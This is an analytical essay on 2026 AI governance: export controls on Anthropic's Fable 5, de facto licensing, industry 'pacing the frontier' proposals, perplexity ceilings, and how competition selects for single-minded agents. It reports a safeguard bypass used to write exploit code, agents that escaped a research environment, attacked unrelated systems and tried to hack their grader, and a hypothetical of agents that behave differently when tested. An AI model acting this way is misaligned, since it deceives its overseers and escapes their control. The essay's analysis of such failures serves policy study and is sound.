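In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

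Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

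The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the government had removed one model for something that others on the market could also do, whereas a licence with a fixed threshold would have treated them alike.

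To get the models back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The Commerce Department's letter formally required a licence, but for exports. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this was legally doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, and someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's code or parameters. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, yet applied to every foreign national.

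Two weeks after the Anthropic case, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict an AI model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

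The general release followed on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that the company had by then made "many changes" after talks with the government. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week. The controls had held back one leading developer for 19 days and another for 13, but not the others.

### A licence without a published test

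Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has argued that these steps amount to a de facto licensing system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, asks which models the system covers and who has seen its rules. In August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner had argued that no single step created a licence, but that OpenAI could hardly treat its "voluntary" request as optional when it had just watched the government force a rival's models off the market. A commentator at a think tank with a different outlook had reached the same conclusion about licensing by June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

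Conner is right that developers now need permission in practice, but they have no standard they can read. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Fable "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", because it came after the release and followed no agreed threshold. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House completed its testing framework in August but has kept it secret.

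Secrecy changes what the filter selects for, because a developer that doesn't know the standard can't build a model to meet it but can try to stay on good terms with the officials who decide. Conner points out that a president could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's in which his family had invested. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over another matter when it acted against Fable. When the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether such a decision was made for safety or out of hostility to the company.

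The one decent argument for secrecy is that developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. Aviation regulators can publish their standards because aircraft can't be trained this way. But this argument justifies hiding only the test questions, as examination boards do, and not what the tests cover, the pass mark or the right of appeal.

A licence that keeps foreigners out also gives their governments a reason to compete. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that the loss of Fable under the US controls helped prompt the British government to study what would happen if it were cut off from American models. Britain has a £500 million fund for domestic AI and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware.

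### Amodei's aircraft comparison and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a licence with a clearer legal basis. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which predates his proposals to slow development, he compares powerful AI models to aircraft. Both are useful enough to build an economy around and can kill many people if badly designed. He would therefore regulate the models much as the FAA regulates aircraft.

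Under his plan, an independent body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research that could make those dangers worse. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

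Private testers could raise a problem seen at Boeing. If developers choose and pay them, lenient testers will get more business than strict ones, and competition will weaken the standard. Government inspections would have to be good enough to prevent this. Even public testers may come to depend on the companies. After the Fable episode, Anthropic promised to provide the government with staff and computing power to help with testing, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. These companies probably know more about the subject than anyone else, but they would be helping to design and run the tests of their own models.

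Amodei admits that good tests are hard to write in advance. He says that under Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are left out. A company can revise its own rules within weeks, but Congress would take much longer to amend a law. That may be a reason to put the list of dangers in the law and leave the tests to an agency.

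David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, calls this idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicts that models would wait in line for approval while China went ahead without the same constraints. He also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In his view, Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

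The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. One reason regulation can favor large companies is that compliance often costs the same whatever a company's size. If testing a model cost $20 million, a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40% of it on the test. Anthropic, whose revenue Kahn reports has reached an annual rate of $65 billion, would spend 0.03%. AEI, a free-market think tank, likewise warns that licensing could become a "competitive moat" around established firms.

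Amodei replies that Anthropic's proposals usually exempt smaller companies or less capable models, and so burden the leaders more than those catching up. This answers the simplest version of the charge, since a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. But it would face the full expense as soon as it became a serious competitor. Developers would also have a reason to stay just under the threshold, as navies built cruisers up to the treaty limit.

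The secret framework of 2026 offers newcomers less protection than Amodei's plan would. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the rules. A newcomer that could pass the test might not know what it requires.

Kahn replied to Sacks that many regulated industries remain competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must obey more safety rules than most AI companies. Large chains find compliance easier, but diners are better off with food inspections than without. Restaurants are a convenient example, however, because almost anyone can afford to open one. Amodei's comparison was with aircraft, and two companies dominate the market for large passenger jets. Certification is only part of the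 reason, because developing a new jet costs billions of dollars anyway, as does training a leading AI model. Boeing and Airbus still compete hard, and two such rivals may be enough to sustain competitive selection on AI agents. Regulatory capture could therefore reduce the number of developers without weakening selection for whatever helps an agent win.

Kahn notes that some of China's rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. But Sacks has identified a real difference between models and aircraft. A regulator can enforce its standard on foreign manufacturers by refusing to let uncertified jets land, but anyone can download a published foreign model and run it at home. An American licence would therefore control American companies much better than it would control the agents Americans use.

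Congress may soon settle some of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, as it would require approval before any advanced model is released.

### Could a licence select against single-minded agents?

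The executive order concerns only hacking. Of Amodei's four areas, loss of control is closest to the worry about coherent maximizers, but testers would look for dangerous behaviour rather than single-minded goal pursuit itself. A regulator would need a test for that trait to select against it.

The test wouldn't have to be very good if every new generation of agents had to pass it and its errors were random. In the earlier example, the odds of meeting a consistent agent grow by 5% a round. If the test wrongly failed 10% of other agents, it would cancel that growth by failing just over 14% of the consistent ones, because 0.9/1.05 is about 0.857.

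They may not. Suppose consistent agents again start with 10% of the market, but one in ten of them looks like an ordinary agent to the testers. The test fails half of the other consistent agents and 10% of all agents that look ordinary, including the disguised ones.

| Round | Consistent agents, no test | Consistent agents, with test | Disguised agents as a share of those that remain with the test |
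|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 2% | 98% |
| 20 | 23% | 3% | over 99% |
| 40 | 44% | 7% | over 99% |
| 60 | 67% | 17% | over 99% |

For the first ten rounds the licence appears to work. Then the consistent agents recover, and by round 48 they are as common as at the start, but the test can no longer detect them. The licence gives the regulator time, which is valuable if somebody uses it to develop a better test. Someone who judged the policy by the share of agents failing the test would see that share fall and wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

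Some licensed products have behaved differently in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company fitted the software to about 11 million vehicles worldwide before the scandal broke in 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on the road.

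Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but AI developers could produce disguised agents without intending to. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten unsafe models, and a developer whose model fails adjusts it and tries again. If every version is unsafe and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Real adjustments might make the model safer, or they might remove only the behaviour that the testers noticed. Anthropic's repair of Fable targeted the behaviour in Amazon's report, which was sensible for a known weakness in a safeguard. Using the same approach on an agent's motives could hide the evidence without changing the motives.

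A strict test might favour consistent agents. An agent with many loosely connected motives that behaves badly in one situation in a thousand has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a test of a thousand varied situations. An agent that wants only one thing could behave well in all thousand if it knows it must pass to get it. An agent that reliably follows its rules would also pass, and it need not have any overriding goal. The regulator would have trouble telling the last two apart, since both would have perfect scores.

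Measuring agents in ordinary use would help, as it did with Volkswagen's cars. A regulator could check samples of what agents do for paying customers and withdraw a licence if the results were bad, much as aviation authorities ground aircraft they have already certified. This would work best against agents that cannot tell when they are being watched. It would also require companies to keep records of customers' activity. Anthropic already keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for attacks on its safeguards, and admits that the policy has put it at a disadvantage with customers.

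A licence on releases would still come too late for some dangers. Kahn reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An AI agent can do harm while its developer is testing it, whereas an aircraft can't hurt passengers before an airline flies it. To cover these dangers, the regulator would have to license training and internal use as well as releases. It would then reach the two levels of selection that operate without any rivals, inside training and among a developer's own versions, but it would depend even more on what the developer chose to show it.

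## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development by agreement

A licence binds only the companies within one government's reach, and those companies still compete to pass the test first. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began proposing that they slow down together, which they call "pacing the frontier". Developers would keep training better models, but only as fast as safety work could keep up. The proposals differ in what they limit, who would check compliance, and what a company would lose by breaking the agreement.

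### An employees' statement and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could move faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei, his Anthropic colleague Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed it and later made proposals of their own.

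In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei says he thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach much about the dangers of strong ones. Two things changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, tried to hack the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like that could be capable of taking over the internet.

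His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

By that night, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed the idea, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Their endorsements included no specific commitments. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, had publicly opposed slowing down.

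### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

The evaluators in Amodei's first step would come from an independent organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, and would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and it had begun working with such evaluators by November 2026, when Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

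Evaluators make it possible to check a later promise to slow down, though they don't slow development themselves. A company would struggle to hide a large training run from people who work alongside its staff. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave and would lose only its reputation, so Amodei wants governments to require them.

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The companies also agreed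 to meet regularly to set common standards.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce timetables for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a meeting of the directors' committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump has called the accord morally binding.

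The accord does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a developer may improve it, so it neither suspends nor slows selection on AI agents. It could redirect selection slightly if investors or customers punished a company for a bad audit. But the auditors assess a company's controls, not the goals of its models, so a developer with an excellent monitoring system could pass even if its agents became more single-minded every year, as long as they caused no trouble.

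### A shared ceiling on perplexity

Pachocki proposed an actual limit on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means its predictions are, on average, as good as a guess between two equally likely options for each token. Researchers often report its logarithm, which they call loss, and a lower figure means a better model.

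Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read the reasoning a model writes out while it works. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the loss uses natural logarithms. He does not know what those capabilities will be.

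Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman took up the idea of limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. They evidently want to limit one thing competitors do without ending competition.

Loss is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4, the one that splits the word into two tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and the one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.47. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any ceiling. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove most of this difference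 if everyone used the same test text.

A developer could also make its score worse on purpose. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite if the test contains one, yet it could still do almost any job. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new way of dividing up text or an unusual choice of training data was cheating or ordinary research.

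Pachocki did not say who would judge such cases. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple ceiling if a reasonable third party ran it, because its faults could be corrected over time and a first limit would make it easier to add others.

### Why a ceiling could mean more reinforcement learning

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover the later reinforcement learning that developers use to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

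OpenAI's models show how much this second stage can add. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese summary of Kaplan's post (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, 2026). A minimum perplexity that fell over time would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

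Kaplan expects developers under such a ceiling to put more effort into reinforcement learning, as navies put theirs into cruisers. He considers reinforcement learning riskier than pretraining. Models learn in environments, which are simulated tasks that reward success, and a badly designed environment can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add three measurements to loss: what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki himself had listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his measure.

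The shift could also affect how consistently agents pursue a goal. Pretraining strengthens whatever helps a model predict the next token in text by millions of people who wanted different things, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a good score at the end of a task, which may last days for an agent. Suppose one agent has a 2% chance each hour of dropping its task for an unrelated motive, and another has a 1% chance. They would finish 98% and 99% of one-hour tasks, but 36% and 61% of 50-hour tasks. Longer tasks therefore make training favour the less distractible agent more strongly.

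A ceiling on perplexity set in 2023 might have permitted most of the improvement in AI agents over the next three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. Amodei judged that the models of 2023 could not act as agents "in any coherent way", but by late 2025 developers were selling agents that worked alone for hours.

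However, an agent can stick to a task without having one consistent ranking of outcomes. Training in thousands of environments with different rewards could just as well produce thousands of shards, each active in its own kind of task. But all the environments give a score, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident that targeted their grader behaved as though they had learned to want high scores in general, which would be a step towards a single goal. One incident is weak evidence, and Kaplan's argument is about misbehaviour in general rather than coherence. I still expect a ceiling to make agents somewhat more consistent, because it shifts effort towards training that rewards finishing long tasks.

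A ceiling would therefore slow selection without suspending it, and might not even delay the outcome. In the earlier example, consistent agents reach half the market after 45 rounds, which takes a little over 11 years if developers release four generations of agents a year. If a ceiling halved that pace, it would take more than 22 years. But if the turn to reinforcement learning also doubled the consistent agents' advantage, from 5% to 10% a round, they would reach half the market in only 23 rounds, or 11.5 years at the slower pace, almost the same as without a ceiling.

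### What checks and penalties change

The employees' complaint that nobody can slow down alone describes a prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented figures below are each company's yearly gain in billions of dollars, minus the expected damage from accidents.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gains 10, B gains 10 | A gains 2, B gains 14 |
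| A races | A gains 14, B gains 2 | A gains 6, B gains 6 |

Both companies do better if both slow down than if both race. But whatever B does, A gains 4 more by racing, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 6.

A penalty changes this if the expected fine is larger than 4. With a fine of 10, inspectors must catch cheating more than 40% of the time. A fine of 4 or less is too small even if they catch every case, and no fine works without inspection. The White House accord's December deadlines come with auditors but no fine, so they would not change either company's choice here.

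Checks can work without fines if the companies watch each other. Suppose that company A cheats, and that company B starts racing as soon as it finds out. A gains 14 a year until then and 6 a year afterward. Over one year, A gains more than an honest company only if it keeps the secret for more than six months. If evaluators expose it after two months, A gains about 7.3, instead of the 10 it would have gained by staying honest. This is the best argument for putting evaluators inside the companies before anyone agrees on a limit.

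The argument fails if a short head start gives a lasting advantage. Suppose A's secret work produces an AI system that speeds up its research so much that A still gains 10 per year after B resumes racing. A then benefits from cheating however quickly B discovers it. Amodei's fear that AI is starting to build better AI is thus both a reason to want an agreement and a reason to doubt that it would hold.

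Companies may also become more tempted to break a ceiling on perplexity the longer it lasts. Larsen and colleagues warn that researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies could not use. Somebody could steal these methods, or a company could break the ceiling and use them all at once. If the gain from racing alone rose from 14 to 20, the expected fine would have to exceed 10. Other ways of slowing down also build up a reserve that could later speed up progress. A company that moves its chips from research on new abilities to safety work can move them back, and one that delays releases accumulates finished models. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on training methods too. They point out that a reserve does more harm than good only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that governments might lift the limits gradually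 or never.

The problem is easier to solve if executives believe that racing is dangerous even for the winner. If the gain from racing alone were 9 instead of 14, each company would prefer to slow down as long as the other did, and would race only if it feared being left behind. Evaluators who could reassure both sides might then be enough. Amodei's essays read as though he sees the choice this way, but a rival cannot distinguish a company that would honour an agreement from one that only says it would.

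Amodei also thinks that a company can improve the payoffs by example. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. In the table, it would raise the gain of 2 that a company gets from slowing down alone, but the gain would have to exceed 6 before slowing down was worthwhile against a rival that raced. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, doubts that this approach goes far enough. He objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to exert this influence, which encourages others to race as well, and that even its own safety standards are badly inadequate.

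### Antitrust law and the charge of self-interest

An agreement among companies to slow down might be illegal. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

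Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each developer could adopt individually. A company that sets its own limit runs less legal risk than one that signs a contract with its rivals, but its rivals cannot enforce that limit.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggest how to organise safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to improve their models could easily move on to release dates and prices, and customers would struggle to tell whether a delay was for safety or profit.

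The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A leading company has an obvious interest in a rule that keeps its rivals from overtaking it.

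How well this objection fits depends on the type of limit. If every developer slows to half speed, the order stays the same and the leader benefits most. A fixed ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, which may help explain why rivals that were behind Anthropic supported a slowdown so readily. Either rule would benefit all the established companies if it kept newcomers out. However, OpenAI gave its competitors useful information when it published its loss figures, which a company interested only in its own position would probably have kept secret.

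A law would avoid some of these difficulties, because obeying it is not conspiring with rivals and it can impose penalties. In his second essay, Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a broader power to regulate the pace of frontier AI development. Under his proposal, states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that complied could still be sued for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

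The speed limit is the part that most directly affects selection. If AI systems designed, tested and replaced one another without people, a round of selection might take hours instead of months, and nobody would be choosing which traits to keep. This is what Boudry and Friederich mean by AI going feral. A limit that kept people involved would slow selection down and let developers keep choosing the traits. They would still look for the same traits, though, because they would still want agents that beat their rivals' agents.

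### How far a lead over China stretches

If every American developer slowed down and foreign developers did not, foreign rivals might take many of their customers. In the two-company example, slowing down together might then be worth only 5 to each American company. Both would do better by racing, which is worth 6 to each, and penalties would only hold them to an agreement they regretted.

Amodei treats the American lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If Chinese developers keep their present speed, the extra time American developers can gain before China catches up is no longer than their lead. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and slows to half speed. China closes the gap by half a month every month and draws level after 18 months. In that time American developers make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety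 work. If they slow to three-quarters speed instead, the lead lasts three years, but they still gain only nine months.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. If the United States leads China by less than that, it could gain that much time only if it lengthened its lead or China slowed down as well. He wants both. Anthropic argues in a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to export controls on chips. Amodei's second essay calls for keeping those controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. He also applauds steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

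The calculation may be too pessimistic. If Chinese developers progress partly by copying American models, they will slow down when there is less to copy, and the lead will last longer. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because slower companies could lose researchers and investors to faster ones.

Some critics oppose giving up any of America's lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump in treating AI as a contest that America has to win. If the winner could dictate terms to everyone else, that would be a powerful reason to keep going. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in the best model turns into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react to an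 overwhelming American lead, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

Export controls and a joint slowdown may therefore work against each other. Controls give Washington time and something to offer in negotiations, but they are also evidence to Beijing that the United States intends to stay ahead. A country that has to accept a permanently inferior position may eventually prefer to risk a race, as Japan's navy did in the 1930s.

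### A treaty that would stop training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, drafted a treaty in 2025 that goes much further than anything the companies suggest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also ban research that made AI training more efficient or the treaty harder to verify.

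Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them, but would have difficulty finding small, undeclared groups of machines. Members could take protective action against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway, whether or not it had joined. The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on outsiders, but by restricting trade in the banned chemicals. Governments might risk a serious confrontation over superintelligence, which few would do over those chemicals, so the treaty's threat is more believable and more dangerous.

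The ban on research answers the objection about unused progress that Larsen and colleagues raise against a perplexity ceiling. It would also be the hardest part to enforce, because a better training method can begin as one person's idea. The Institute concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Of all these schemes, the treaty comes closest to suspending selection, because it would stop most of the training in which new traits arise. But people could keep using existing models. Companies would still write new instructions for them, connect them to new tools and combine them into teams, and customers would keep the combinations that got the most work done. In market simulations by Pilgrim and colleagues, selection on the instructions alone was enough to transform how agents behaved. A treaty on training would not slow that kind of selection, although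 the selection could act only on abilities the existing models already had.

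## One AI developer or system without rivals

All of these agreements leave several developers in business. A merger would leave only one, as would a lead so large that nobody wanted the other companies' models. Competition among developers would then stop, but the surviving company would still train models, compare versions and choose which to deploy.

### One development cycle

This company might build a new agent for office work by taking a pretrained model and improving it with reinforcement learning on thousands of practice tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, describes the model as a collection of cognitive patterns. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to reward, whether or not the company has rivals.

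The staff then compare versions. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how reinforcement learning is run in practice, distinguishes between picking the best saved model from one training run and deciding whether a proposed change should replace the current model. *Scale and Selection* (2026) tested rules for accepting changes by having an AI program repeatedly rewrite the software around a model that controls robots. The agent got worse within ten rounds when every rewrite became the new starting point, but improved over thirty rounds when a rewrite had to beat the current version on the same tasks. With 100 practice tasks, eight of the 30 rewrites passed that test, and success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 51% to 67%.

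Finally, managers allocate work, chips and money among the agents. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) contrasts this with promoting people, since a company has a limited number of senior posts but can copy a successful agent into every department at once. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats test scores as selection pressure because high-scoring models attract use and funding, and developers then build more new models from them. Inside a monopoly, managers' budget decisions could have the same effect.

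| Stage | What varies | What decides which variants spread | Needs a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reward | Patterns inside one network | The reward | No |
| Comparing and choosing | Saved models and proposed changes | Test results and staff preferences | No |
| Assigning work | Agents in different jobs | Managers' budgets | No |
| Selling | Developers | Customers and investors | Yes |

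Some researchers would not call training a form of selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the growth of a single organism, and applies the comparison with evolution only to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators. Whether or not training counts as selection, it can change an agent's traits without any competitor.

### The best of ten versions

Suppose the company trains ten versions of its agent, tests them and releases the one with the highest score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with coherence, the released version's expected coherence is 0.5 × 1.54, or about 0.77 standard deviations above average. A version at that level is more coherent than about 78% of the versions the company might have trained.

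The strength of this selection depends on the number of versions compared, not the number of companies. If five rivals each made ten versions and every customer moved to the best of the 50, that version's expected score would be 2.25 standard deviations above average and its expected coherence 1.12. If one company bought the other four and tested all 50 versions itself, selection would be just as strong. If it tested only two, the expected coherence of the better one would be only 0.28 standard deviations above average.

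Nobody has measured the correlation of 0.5 assumed here. *Latent Coherence* (2026) offers a rough comparison from seven language models. When a model's probability judgments contradicted one another, its answers tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But that result compares answers within each model and concerns beliefs rather than goals.

Luck also weakens the effect. In one run of *CoEvoBench* (2026), AI researchers built an agent that solved 42 of the 51 tasks used to choose it, but only 22 of 51 new ones. A developer who keeps the top-scoring agent is therefore selecting partly for luck. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, the correlation between measured scores and coherence would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, and the gain in coherence from 0.77 to 0.54. Better tests would strengthen the selection, and developers have many other reasons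 to want them.

### What a monopolist can afford

A monopoly removes the pressure to release early, cut prices or skimp on safety. Boeing hurried to update the 737 because Airbus was taking its customers. A sole AI developer could spend another six months on testing without losing customers to a rival.

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, doubt that a single project would reduce racing as much as it first seems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) Teams inside one project may race each other, and governments could use regulation to calm a race among several companies. Competition can also raise standards because rivals have a reason to scrutinise one another's systems, and a monopolist's customers would lose the benefit of that scrutiny.

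The company could also use its freedom to choose less single-minded agents. If it can measure coherence, it can subtract some of it from each version's performance score before choosing. With the same ten versions and the same correlation, the expected results, in standard deviations from the average, are:

| What the company maximises | Performance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | +1.54 | +0.77 |
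| Performance minus half of coherence | +1.33 | 0 |
| Performance minus coherence | +0.77 | −0.77 |

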